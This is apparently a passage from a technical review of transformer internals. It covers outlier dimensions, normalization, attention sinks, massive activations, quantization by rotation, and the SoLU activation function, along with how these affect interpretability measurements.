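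The hypothesis is harder to apply to pre-norm models. In GPT-2, a pre-norm model, Kovaleva and colleagues found a similar effect in the output matrices of the feed-forward networks instead of in LayerNorm. Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, revived the hypothesis for GPT-2 and the LLaMA models by testing the two steps of normalization separately. They counted coordinates that were large on average and varied little between tokens. Dividing by σ added none, but multiplying by the gain added many. Replacing the responsible gains with the average gain removed some of them. However, they counted outliers in the normalized copy that a component reads. In a pre-norm model, that copy can contain large values that hurt quantization even when the residual stream has none.

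In the residual streams of recent models, the gains of outlier dimensions are often unusually small. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* describes a model with 24.6 billion parameters in which most gains were close to 1, but the gain of the outlier dimension fell as low as 0.004. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that the final LayerNorm of a vision model with 7 billion parameters also learned to shrink the outlier dimensions substantially. These gains nearly erase the outlier coordinates, so they can't be what makes those coordinates large.

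### Outliers without learned gains

Training models without per-coordinate gains is a more direct test. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a single gain and no mean subtraction. It performed as well as a model with ordinary LayerNorm, and its activations were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

He et al. extended this test to models of about 130 million parameters trained on computer code. They compared LayerNorm, RMSNorm and a simpler RMSNorm with no learned parameters, and tried both pre-norm and post-norm placement. Outliers appeared every time, and kurtosis was highest in the pre-norm model whose normalization layers had no learned parameters.

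Outlier dimensions therefore require neither learned gains nor mean subtraction. But every model in these comparisons still divided each token's vector by its size, so the experiments don't rule out that normalization contributes in some other way. Elhage and colleagues tested only whether normalization's dependence on the axes caused the outliers.

### The Outlier Protected block

Removing normalization altogether is difficult to test fairly. Models without it often train slowly or fail, and a poorly trained model might have fewer outliers simply because it has learned less. He and colleagues therefore designed the Outlier Protected (OP) block, which replaces the main benefits of normalization by other means. It computes

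x′ = x + s₁ · Attention(x)

output = x′ + s₂ · FFN(αx′),

where FFN is the feed-forward network and s₁, s₂ and α are scaling factors.

The factors s₁ and s₂ reduce what each component adds to the residual stream. Pre-norm models do this implicitly, because each component reads a vector of standard size. Its output therefore stays about the same size while the stream grows, so later additions make up less and less of the stream. Without normalization, the outputs would grow along with the stream. In a model with L layers, He and colleagues set the factors to around 1/√L. If L components each add an independent contribution with variance 1, the total variance is L, but multiplying each one by 1/√L reduces the total to 1.

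The OP block also has to keep attention from concentrating on too few tokens. An attention head assigns weights aⱼ to the tokens it can read from, and the weights sum to 1. Their entropy, −Σ aⱼ log aⱼ, is highest when the weights are equal and zero when one token receives all the weight. If the scores used to compute the weights grow too large, the entropy falls towards zero and training can fail. Standard normalization partly prevents this by limiting the size of the vectors from which a head computes its queries and keys. The OP block usually normalizes the queries and keys themselves, a method called QK-Norm. It therefore still uses some normalization, but this affects only how strongly tokens attend to each other.

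The third factor, α, is optional and keeps the inputs to the activation function close to 1 in size. It is unnecessary with ReLU, because multiplying ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number.

The OP block matched a standard pre-norm block with LayerNorm when He and colleagues trained both with AdamW on 3 to 4 billion tokens of books:

| Parameters | Perplexity, standard block | Perplexity, OP block |
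|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 19.1 | 18.9 |
| 320 million | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.9 | 13.9 |

This result required controlling attention. At 320 million parameters, a model without normalization or QK-Norm reached a perplexity of only 16.6 at the same learning rate, and it could be trained only with a more numerically stable implementation of attention. The comparison slightly favors the OP block, though, because adding QK-Norm to the standard block improved its perplexity to 16.0.

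The difference in outliers was much larger. In the 1.2-billion-parameter models, the kurtosis of the coordinates' root-mean-square values exceeded 1,000 in one layer of the standard model but reached only about 20 in the OP model. In a longer run on 90 billion tokens, the OP model's kurtosis stayed at least ten times lower than the standard model's. In the short 7-billion-parameter runs, peak kurtosis stayed below 10 with the OP block but exceeded 600 with the standard block, at about the same loss. He et al. had tuned the default settings for the standard block, which should have favoured it.

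They also put a single LayerNorm back into an OP model, just before the output head. Kurtosis rose in the last few blocks before the new layer and hardly changed in earlier ones. This is perhaps the clearest evidence that normalization itself promotes outliers, because the LayerNorm was the only change and the effect appeared next to it.

### How much of the effect comes from removing normalization

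The OP block differs from a standard block in several ways, so He and colleagues also made the changes one at a time in a 130-million-parameter model. The table gives peak kurtosis in the residual stream entering the second block, averaged over three random seeds. Each row adds a change to the row above.

| Change | Peak kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm block with RMSNorm | 131.8 |
| Reduce what each component adds to the stream | 46.4 |
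| Add QK-Norm | 12.7 |
| Remove normalization before the feed-forward network | 11.8 |
| Remove normalization before queries and keys | 6.4 |
| Remove normalization before values (the OP block) | 4.3 |

He and colleagues reduced kurtosis by about 90% before removing any normalization layers. Removing the layers then cut the remaining kurtosis by about two thirds, but this second reduction is less certain because the kurtosis of 12.7 had a standard deviation of 10.2 across seeds. Kurtosis averaged 64.0 in another variant, which had no normalization before the values and the feed-forward network and did not use QK-Norm. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) also found that QK-Norm suppresses outliers. A standard model with 160 million parameters developed an outlier dimension with an excess kurtosis of 81, while a version with QK-Norm did not and had about the same perplexity.

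Much of the OP block's low kurtosis comes from controlling attention and limiting what components write to the residual stream, so crediting it mainly to the absence of normalization would be misleading.

Other work suggests that normalizing a component's output can also reduce outliers. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* tests the OP block with all matrix multiplications inside the transformer blocks, including those in attention, in an 8-bit number format. Training diverged, partly because the learned gains in QK-Norm grew uncontrollably. Holding these gains fixed delayed the divergence, but training succeeded only after the researchers also normalized each component's output before adding it to the stream. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that sandwich normalization, which normalizes both a component's input and its output, suppresses massive activations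 without measurably worsening the model.

Pre-norm layers limit the size of a component's input but not of its output, so large values can build up in the stream. The stream's overall size also doesn't affect what the next component computes, because multiplying the whole stream by 10 leaves Norm(x) unchanged. McClendon and colleagues point out that size does affect the backward pass, which computes the gradients used in training. A vector ten times as long needs a change ten times as large to alter its direction equally, so the gradient that passes back through the normalization layer is a tenth as large.

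### Large values as a volume control

Normalization may also make large values useful. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* argues that models use outliers to shrink the other coordinates. Suppose a vector has 1,000 coordinates, one of them an outlier of 30 and the rest with variance 1. Its root mean square is about 1.4, so RMSNorm shrinks the ordinary coordinates to about 0.73 of their size. If the outlier grows to 100, the root mean square rises to 3.3 and the ordinary coordinates shrink to 0.30 of their size. The model can then use a tiny gain to remove the outlier itself from the component's input, which would explain the gain of 0.004.

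The researchers tested this by adding a learned multiplier for each coordinate before the division, so that a modest value in the stream could have the same effect inside the normalization layer as a large one. In a 2-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from about 2,800 to 640, and the loss improved slightly, from 1.957 to 1.954. This supports the idea that the model uses the large value more for its effect on the division than for any information it carries.

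They also replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh, which applies γ tanh(αx) + β to each coordinate separately, so a large value in one coordinate cannot shrink the others. The largest activation dropped from about 6,000 to 73, but the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216, and training was stable only at a much lower learning rate. In contrast, *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), which introduced the method, reports stable training and comparable performance, and *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found no measurable drop in performance. Of these three studies, the two that examined outliers both found fewer of them, even though Dynamic Tanh depends on the axes more than RMSNorm does. An operation can therefore treat every coordinate separately without making any of them extreme.

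Rescaling doesn't require the large value to lie on a single coordinate. Per-coordinate gains would make a value on a single coordinate easy to erase, but the models without gains had outliers too.

### Similar tokens and high kurtosis

He and colleagues propose another link between normalization and outliers, based on how similar different tokens' vectors are. Let X be a matrix of n of these vectors, with one row per token and one column per coordinate, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of rows, and XᵀX contains the inner product of every pair of columns.

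The squared entries of these two matrices always have the same sum, because Tr(XᵀXXᵀX) = Tr(XXᵀXXᵀ). The diagonal entries of XᵀX are the coordinates' total squared values, and their squares add up to n²d times the kurtosis of the coordinates' root-mean-square values. Therefore

n²d · kurtosis + (squared off-diagonal entries of XᵀX) = (squared entries of XXᵀ).

The right-hand side grows when tokens become more similar. If all tokens have the same length, it is nd² when they are orthogonal and n²d² when they are identical. The second case is called rank collapse, and deep transformers tend towards it. As the right-hand side grows, the left-hand side must grow too, so either the kurtosis or the off-diagonal entries must increase.

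Two tokens with two coordinates each are enough to show both possibilities:

| Token vectors | Squared entries of XXᵀ | n²d · kurtosis | Off-diagonal part | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, −1) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 16 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| (√2, 0) and (√2, 0) | 16 | 16 | 0 | 2 |

Making the tokens identical doubles the total. In the second row, the increase is entirely in the correlation between the two coordinates, and kurtosis doesn't change. In the third row, the increase is entirely in kurtosis. The last two rows differ only by a 45-degree rotation.

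He and colleagues call their argument not fully rigorous because similar tokens allow high kurtosis but don't guarantee it. They prove that similarity raises kurtosis in a special case, where activations are normally distributed, coordinates are independent and every pair of tokens has the same correlation ρ. With many tokens, the expected kurtosis in this case is 1 + 2ρ², which never exceeds 3, while kurtosis in trained models reaches the hundreds.

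The identity does show that high kurtosis requires high similarity between tokens. If all token vectors have the same length, kurtosis can be at most d times their average squared cosine similarity, because the off-diagonal part can't be negative. A kurtosis of 1,000 in a model with 2,048 coordinates therefore requires a typical similarity of at least 0.7. Consistent with this, He and colleagues found that average similarity peaked at over 0.8 in the layer of the 1.2-billion-parameter standard model whose kurtosis exceeded 1,000. Kurtosis and similarity generally rose and fell together across layers and during training.

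That pattern can't show whether the similarity or the kurtosis comes first. If every token has a value of 30 in the same coordinate and independent values of variance 1 in 999 others, the shared outlier alone gives any two tokens a cosine similarity of about 0.47. Interventions don't settle the order either, because they tend to change both quantities. Putting the final LayerNorm back raised both in the same blocks, and reducing what components add to the stream lowered both. It is also unclear why normalization should make tokens more similar. Some theoretical work on untrained networks with different architectures predicts that it makes them less similar.

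### Normalization and Adam together

Changing the optimizer can break the link between token similarity and kurtosis. He and colleagues compared Adam and Adafactor with versions that apply the same rules in rotated coordinates. Training with the rotated versions made tokens more similar to each other but kurtosis much lower. Correlations between coordinates made up nearly all of the total in the identity, as in the second row of the example. With the ordinary versions, kurtosis made up a larger share.

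He et al. also varied the block and the optimizer together in models with 125 million parameters. SOAP is the rotated version of Adam. The kurtosis values are averages across layers after training.

| Block | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 |
| OP | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 |
| Standard pre-norm | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 |
| OP | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 |

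Either change removes most of the outliers, and the two together bring kurtosis close to its minimum of 1. He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between pre-norm layers and per-coordinate scaling. The table alone is also consistent with two separate causes whose effects multiply, since SOAP reduces kurtosis roughly tenfold with either block. The similarity measurements strengthen the case for an interaction. With normalization, a large component shared by many tokens does little harm and may be useful, and Adam's scaling tends to concentrate it on a few coordinates.

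Even together, they don't make extreme outliers inevitable. In *TWEO*, Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025) suppressed these outliers by adding a penalty to the training loss, without changing the architecture, and matched the performance of ordinary training. They attribute extreme outliers to weight matrices whose vectors point in nearly the same direction, and argue that the training data plays no part. Because some outliers remain even in the OP block, He and colleagues suspect that outliers partly reflect the task.

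## What outlier dimensions do and how they distort measurements

He and colleagues suspect that outlier dimensions partly reflect the task. If so, disabling them should make a model worse. It usually does, but the drop in performance has several possible explanations.

### Disabling outlier dimensions

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT-base's two outlier dimensions by setting their gains and biases to zero in every layer, which changed 48 of the model's 110 million parameters. BERT's loss on its training task, filling in hidden words, rose from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling two random dimensions raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a related model, disabling the outliers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85. They also disabled the outlier dimensions in copies of BERT fine-tuned (trained further) on specific tasks. Scores fell by 28 points on a test of whether one sentence implies another, and by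 44 points on a test of sentence similarity.

Disabling the outliers before fine-tuning, however, lowered no score by more than 3 points. A short period of training was apparently enough for the rest of the network to take over the two coordinates' function.

*LLM.int8()* (2022) extended this work to larger models that predict the next token and related the outliers to model size. Its method stores the outlier dimensions in 16 bits and everything else in 8, because performance collapses if the outliers are also in low precision, as Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) summarize in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*.

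None of this proves that an outlier dimension carries information. Setting a large coordinate to zero also makes all the others larger after normalization, so a model could fail simply because every later component receives inputs of the wrong size.

The limit usually does less harm if it applies throughout training. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, capping the residual stream's values at 100 made training diverge, but a cap of 1,000 raised the loss only from 1.964 to 1.970. With a modified attention module, described below, a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003.

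The damage also depends on which layers the researcher changes. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, set single coordinates to zero in one late layer at a time. In the final layers of the early language models GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the largest coordinates barely changed the predictions. Kovaleva and colleagues had found serious damage in XLNet, but they had disabled its outliers in every layer.

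### A link to frequent words

The most specific proposal about what outlier dimensions do is that they help models handle the very uneven frequencies of words. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) found that the size of BERT's two outlier coordinates correlated with how often the input token occurred in the training data. It found no outliers in a protein model and an audio model, both with vocabularies of only 30 to 40 tokens. But it did find them in a vision transformer, which has no word vocabulary, so word frequency can't be the only cause.

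A coordinate's correlation with frequency also doesn't show what the coordinate does. Coordinate 381 correlated most strongly with frequency in the middle layers, where disabling it did the most harm. Coordinate 308 correlated most strongly in the early layers, but disabling it did more harm in the late ones.

Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, studied the last layer of eight newer models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if its median value over 50,000 texts was among the top 1% of all values in the layer. They set these coordinates to zero and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly. The table shows results for six of the models.

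| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy | Accuracy without them | Distinct tokens predicted | Distinct tokens without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 8,029 | 1,821 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 7,911 | 9,026 |
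| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 8,229 | 8,539 |

Removing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In five of the eight models, including the first three in the table, removing the outlier dimensions made the predictions more varied and shifted them towards rarer tokens. When Macocco and colleagues kept only the outlier dimensions, these models mostly predicted very common tokens such as "the" and "in".

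Each token's score can be split into the part from the outlier dimensions and the part from all other coordinates. When Pythia-12B predicted a very common token, its 36 outlier dimensions contributed about as much to that token's score as the other 5,084 coordinates combined. The outliers added about 5 to the score of "the" even in contexts where the model predicted "States". The model still chose "States" because the other coordinates outweighed this contribution.

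The outlier dimensions therefore work much like a fixed bonus for common tokens, which a learned offset in the output head could also provide. An inspector can describe their combined effect and confirm it by intervening on them. But because the bonus hardly depends on context, the inspector can learn little from their values about how the model is processing a particular text.

This explanation doesn't cover every model. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outlier dimensions' contributions nearly cancelled out. In StableLM-12B, removing them made the predictions less varied. The BERT result also contradicts the explanation, since Puccetti and colleagues found that the model's predictions shifted toward more common tokens without its outliers. Macocco and colleagues suggest that different model types and definitions may explain the disagreement. Most of the outlier dimensions they studied were large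 only near the end of the network, so these may differ in kind from the outliers that persist through BERT's layers.

The preference for common tokens also appeared before most of the outliers did. After 500 training steps, Pythia-12B had only one outlier dimension, but it already predicted words such as "the" and "and" too often. It had 38 outlier dimensions by step 4,000, and only 11 of these were still outliers at the end of training. Dong and colleagues similarly found that large values moved between coordinates early in training and later settled in a few of them. The tendency to predict common tokens may therefore develop first and only later come to depend on particular coordinates.

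### Are outlier dimensions just optimizer artefacts?

*From Attention to Activation* proposes that outlier dimensions are a by-product of the optimizer and don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the input, on the grounds that the same coordinates are large whatever the text. But a dimension that is always large can still have a function, either as a bias toward common tokens or as the volume control described in the previous section.

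The rotation experiments support the artefact view more strongly, because models in them trained just as well without large values on single coordinates. But these models might still have a large component in some other direction. Word frequency or normalization could explain why a model learns this component, while Adam might explain only why it is concentrated on a few coordinates. Researchers could test this by looking in every direction for a constant push towards common tokens in a model trained with OrthoAdam.

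### How massive activations arise

Unlike outlier dimensions, massive activations appear only at particular tokens. They often occur together with attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first in the sequence) that receive a lot of attention but carry little relevant information.

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* traces how a massive activation forms in Llama 2 7B. The feed-forward networks in this model multiply two projections of their input together, so their output can grow with the square of the input. If h is the normalized input, one early network writes approximately

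λₖ(s · h)²

to certain coordinates k, where λₖ is very large and s is a direction that these coordinates share. Most tokens have almost no component along s. The first token does, because it can attend only to itself. Attention therefore applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns its vector towards s. Across seven Llama and Qwen models, at least 98% of the vocabulary triggered a massive activation when placed first. The value then persists through the middle layers until a late network writes a similar value with the opposite sign.

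After normalization, the few outlier coordinates make up nearly the whole vector, so the next component receives almost the same input for the first tokens of two different texts. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and make representations less diverse.

It is unclear whether models need these large values. When Raman and colleagues set them to zero in the output of LLaMA-2-13B's feed-forward networks, perplexity rose from 4.4 to over a million. When they zeroed the large values one step earlier, before each network's final matrix, perplexity stayed at 4.4. Both interventions kept massive activations out of the residual stream, so the results are hard to reconcile.

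### Why softmax produces attention sinks

An attention head computes a score xⱼ for each token it can read from. The softmax function turns these scores into weights:

aⱼ = exp(xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ).

A head's attention weights always sum to 1, however low the scores are. If a head can read from five tokens and scores each one −5, each weight is 0.2, the same as if every score were 5. The head then adds a mixture of five irrelevant tokens to the residual stream.

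The head can add almost nothing by putting most of its weight on a token whose value vector (the information the head would copy from it) is close to zero. The first token works well for this because every later token can read from it. *From Attention to Activation* tested this by letting the first ten tokens all read from one another. The sink moved from the first token to the fifth, which suggests that being readable by other tokens matters more than being first.

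The same paper tested a modified function called softmax-1:

aⱼ = exp(xⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(xₖ)).

The extra 1 acts like an imaginary token with a score of 0 and nothing to copy, so a head can give almost no attention to the real tokens. Five scores of −5 now produce weights that sum to only 0.03, while five scores of 5 still produce weights that sum to 0.999.

In a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters, softmax-1 reduced the first token's share of attention from 46% to 4% without making the model worse, but the outlier dimensions remained. All four models in the earlier comparison of optimizers used softmax-1, and the one trained with Adam still had a kurtosis of 140. This is good evidence that attention sinks do not cause outlier dimensions.

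### Gated attention

Gated attention is another way to switch off a head. It multiplies the head's output by factors that the model computes, so the head can reduce its contribution without an attention sink. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* tested this and other changes by training 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio measures how widespread attention sinks are.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
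|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Gates that depend on the token's current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gates that are the same for every token | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Normalize each component's output as well as its input | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Train only on predictions with long preceding text | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Gates removed most sinks only if they could respond to the current context, which supports the idea that sinks serve as a makeshift gate. The last two rows show that sinks and massive activations can also occur separately. Normalizing outputs removed most of the massive activations but kept the sinks. Training only on long contexts removed most of the sinks and made the massive activations ten times larger.

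*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that ordinary softmax attention must form sinks on certain tasks, in which the correct behaviour depends on a trigger. This is compatible with the results for softmax-1 and gating, because both methods change the attention mechanism.

Outlier dimensions can remain when attention sinks and massive activations are gone. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* examined GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model whose attention includes learned sinks that aren't real tokens. The model had no attention sinks on real tokens and no massive activations, but it still had outlier dimensions. Qwen3-Next, which uses gated attention, had weak sinks and no value above 38.5, but one coordinate was consistently larger than the rest.

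A coordinate can also belong to both categories. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, coordinate 1423 exceeds 1,000 on the first token and remains unusually large on most others. The early results for BERT may involve a similar mixture, since Puccetti and colleagues found that disabling BERT's outliers also stopped its heads from concentrating attention on special tokens and punctuation.

### Effects on similarity measures

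Inspectors often use cosine similarity to judge whether a model represents two tokens in a similar way. It is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. Two unrelated vectors with 1,000 coordinates usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero. The shared value of 30 from the earlier example raises this to about

900 / (900 + 999) = 0.47.

The shared coordinate also narrows the range of similarity scores. If the other coordinates have a similarity of 0.5, the whole vectors have a similarity of 0.74.

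Timkey and van Schijndel measured this effect by splitting cosine similarity into one contribution per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖). In the second-to-last layer of XLNet, one of the 768 coordinates accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity between random tokens.

A constant outlier would raise every similarity but leave the ranking of pairs mostly intact. Real outliers vary, which does more harm. In XLNet's last layer, similarities computed without the largest coordinate explained only 3% of the variance in those computed with it. The figure was 99.8% for Word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector.

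A few coordinates had hidden information about word meanings in late layers, which led earlier studies using cosine similarity to conclude that these layers represent word meanings poorly. When Timkey and van Schijndel standardized each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, similarities in late layers matched human judgments roughly as well as those in the middle layers, or better.

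### Effects on probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the text from a weighted sum of a model's activations. A constant outlier need not affect the probe, because the probe's offset can cancel it. An outlier that varies is more of a problem because many training methods penalize squared weights. A coordinate that varies ten times as much as another needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, so it incurs a hundredth of the penalty. The probe may therefore rely on an outlier that tracks punctuation or word frequency, even if smaller coordinates represent the property more directly. Standardizing the coordinates before training the probe removes this advantage.

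Sparse autoencoders have a related problem because their training objective includes the squared reconstruction error. In the example with one coordinate at 30, that coordinate accounts for 47% of the vector's average squared length, so an autoencoder that reproduced only this constant would seem to explain almost half of the activations. A learned offset can absorb the constant, and measuring error relative to the average vector prevents the misleading score.

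Massive activations are harder for an autoencoder to account for because they occur at only a few tokens. A single value of 1,000 has a square of one million, while an ordinary token in the example has a total squared length of about 1,900. Failing to reconstruct that one value therefore adds as much squared error as failing to reconstruct more than 500 ordinary tokens. An inspector can avoid this by leaving out the affected tokens, but the autoencoder then provides no information about them.

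### Spreading an outlier is different from removing it

Developers have a strong practical reason to get rid of large coordinates, because they make low-precision formats less accurate. Suppose a simple 4-bit format represents values as whole multiples of a step size, from −7 to 7 steps. If the largest value is 30, each step must be about 4.3, and most ordinary values round to zero. If the largest value is 4, the step can be about 0.6.

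*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) does this by rotating a finished model with Hadamard matrices, whose entries differ only in sign. A 2×2 Hadamard matrix turns (30, 0) into about (21.2, 21.2), and larger ones spread a value evenly over many coordinates. The method builds the rotation into the weights, as described in the first section, so the model's output stays the same apart from rounding. It also adds rotations inside the attention modules and feed-forward networks. With 4-bit weights and activations, Llama 2 70B kept 99% of its accuracy on a set of standard tasks, and its perplexity rose by at most 0.47.

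Rotation, however, leaves much of the original problem in place for an inspector because it preserves lengths and angles. Two vectors that shared a coordinate of 30 before rotation still share a component of length 30 afterwards, in a different direction. Their kurtosis falls from about 225 to 3, but their cosine similarity stays at 0.47. The table compares rotation with two methods that remove the shared component.

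| Operation | Kurtosis | Cosine similarity of unrelated tokens | Model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | 0.47 | Unchanged |
| Rotate the whole model | 3 | 0.47 | Unchanged |
| Subtract the average vector from a copy of the activations | 3 | 0 | Unchanged |
| Set the coordinate to zero inside the model | 3 | 0 | Usually changes |

Rotation can make the distortion harder to correct. Suppose the outlier has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 30, while every other coordinate has a standard deviation of 1. In the original axes, standardization shrinks the outlier to the scale of the rest. After a Hadamard rotation, every coordinate has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so standardization rescales them all by about the same factor and the high-variance direction still dominates. The inspector then has to find that direction by another method, such as principal component analysis,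 which finds the directions of greatest variance.

The same caution applies to models trained with rotated optimizers. He and colleagues found that these optimizers lowered kurtosis but made tokens more similar to one another, as a large shared direction not aligned with the axes would. Reporting average cosine similarity alongside kurtosis would help distinguish a model that has lost its outliers from one that has only spread them across many dimensions.

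## How activation functions make single neurons more or less readable

Outlier dimensions align with residual stream coordinates as a side effect of training. A feed-forward network's neurons are special axes by design, because the activation function acts on each neuron's value separately. This gives an inspector more reason to expect meaning from a single neuron than from a single residual coordinate. Many neurons still respond to several unrelated concepts, and researchers have tried to change this by replacing the activation function.

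### Why features tend to line up with neurons

An activation function lets a feed-forward network filter out weak signals, which matrix multiplication alone cannot do. Suppose a neuron's input is 3 when the token is "blue" and at most 1 for any other token. Subtracting 1 and applying ReLU gives 2 for "blue" and 0 for everything else. This works because the neuron represents only "blue". If the network spread "blue" over several neurons that also carried other features, each cutoff would apply to a mixture of features rather than to "blue" alone.

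Training therefore tends somewhat to align features with neurons. But Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Softmax Linear Units* that this only makes alignment plausible, because a model may gain more by storing more features than it has neurons, which forces features to share neurons.

### When sharing a neuron costs little

Suppose a layer has four ReLU neurons and six features, each either off (0) or on (1). Four neurons form six pairs, so each feature can have its own pair and add 1 to both neurons in it when on. Feature A uses neurons 1 and 2, and feature B uses neurons 1 and 3, so they share neuron 1. A neuron in a later layer can read A by computing ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1), where n₁ and n₂ are the values of neurons 1 and 2.

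| Features on | Values of the four neurons | Reading of A | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B and the feature on neurons 2 and 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

The readings are all correct when at most one feature is on, and at least one of the six is wrong when two or more are on. When features are rare, sharing neurons causes fewer errors than giving four features a neuron each and ignoring the other two. If each feature is on for 1% of tokens, independently of the others, sharing causes errors on about 0.15% of tokens, and ignoring two features causes errors on 2%. If each feature is on for 30% of tokens, sharing causes errors on 58% of tokens, and ignoring two features causes errors on 51%.

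As in Shi and colleagues' example of two features stored in a single number, a weighted sum alone cannot recover the features, so the cutoff in the later neuron is essential. The activation function thus makes neurons more readable by making features more likely to line up with them, but less readable by making it easier for features to share them.

### The Softmax Linear Unit

Elhage and colleagues tried to discourage sharing with a new activation function, the Softmax Linear Unit (SoLU):

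SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x).

SoLU computes x · softmax(x), where x is the vector of all the neurons' inputs and softmax is the function that turns attention scores into weights. Many models when SoLU was introduced used GELU, which is approximately x · sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid multiplies each neuron's input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that input. SoLU's factors depend on all the inputs and sum to 1, so a large input to one neuron reduces the others' outputs. For example, SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02).

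SoLU also shrinks features more when they are spread over many neurons. Suppose a layer has eight neurons. A feature that lies on one of them, (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), has length 4, and SoLU reduces this to 3.55. A feature spread over four neurons, (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0), also has length 4, but SoLU reduces it to 0.88. GELU leaves both lengths almost unchanged, at about 4.0 and 3.9.

On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more readable, but models using it performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. One would expect this if ordinary models rely on features that share neurons.

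Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU, which restored the performance. They trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and the difference in loss was mostly within 0.01, on losses of 1.6 to 3. Results on standard tasks were similar overall, though SoLU seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions. Training was less than 1% slower. They had not tuned any settings for SoLU, so the comparison probably doesn't overstate its performance.

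### How raters judged the neurons

At each of five model sizes, Elhage and colleagues drew 60 random neurons from the ordinary model and 60 from the SoLU model. For each neuron, one of the researchers spent a minute or two reading about 20 text snippets in which it had especially high values, without knowing which model it came from. The researcher marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "phrases relating to music", explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

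In models with 1 to 40 layers, raters judged about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 33% and 42%. With only 60 neurons per model, chance would typically produce a difference of about 9 points, so the gain in the 64-layer model may not be real. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent concepts too sophisticated for raters to recognize in two minutes, but they did not test this.

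The extra LayerNorm may account for part of the gain in smaller models. A 16-layer model with the LayerNorm but not SoLU scored about halfway between the other two.

Some of the neurons were quite specific. One responded to numbers only when they counted people, and three others responded to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. In the one-layer model, Elhage and colleagues could also check their interpretations against the weights, because only a final normalization lies between a neuron's output and the output head. For example, one neuron responded to base64, a way of encoding data as text. Its output weights raised the scores of random-looking mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words.

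Elhage and colleagues pointed out a serious weakness in the ratings in a later note. A neuron can respond to one concept when its value is high and to many others when its value is low, and raters who see only the highest values will miss this. The problem is worse for a function like SoLU, which was designed to make large activations stand out. Elhage and colleagues no longer consider the ratings a good guide for choosing architectures.

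### How the extra LayerNorm restores spread-out features

LayerNorm's output doesn't depend on the overall scale of its input, so it reverses SoLU's suppression whenever SoLU suppresses the whole vector. The table continues the example with eight neurons and leaves out LayerNorm's learned gain and bias.

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| Feature on one neuron: 4, and seven zeros | 3.55, and seven zeros | 2.65, and seven values of −0.38 |
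| Feature on four neurons: four 2s and four zeros | Four values of 0.44 and four zeros | Four values of 1 and four of −1 |
| Both features, on separate neurons: 4, four 2s and three zeros | 2.51, four values of 0.17 and three zeros | 2.63, four values of −0.29 and three of −0.50 |

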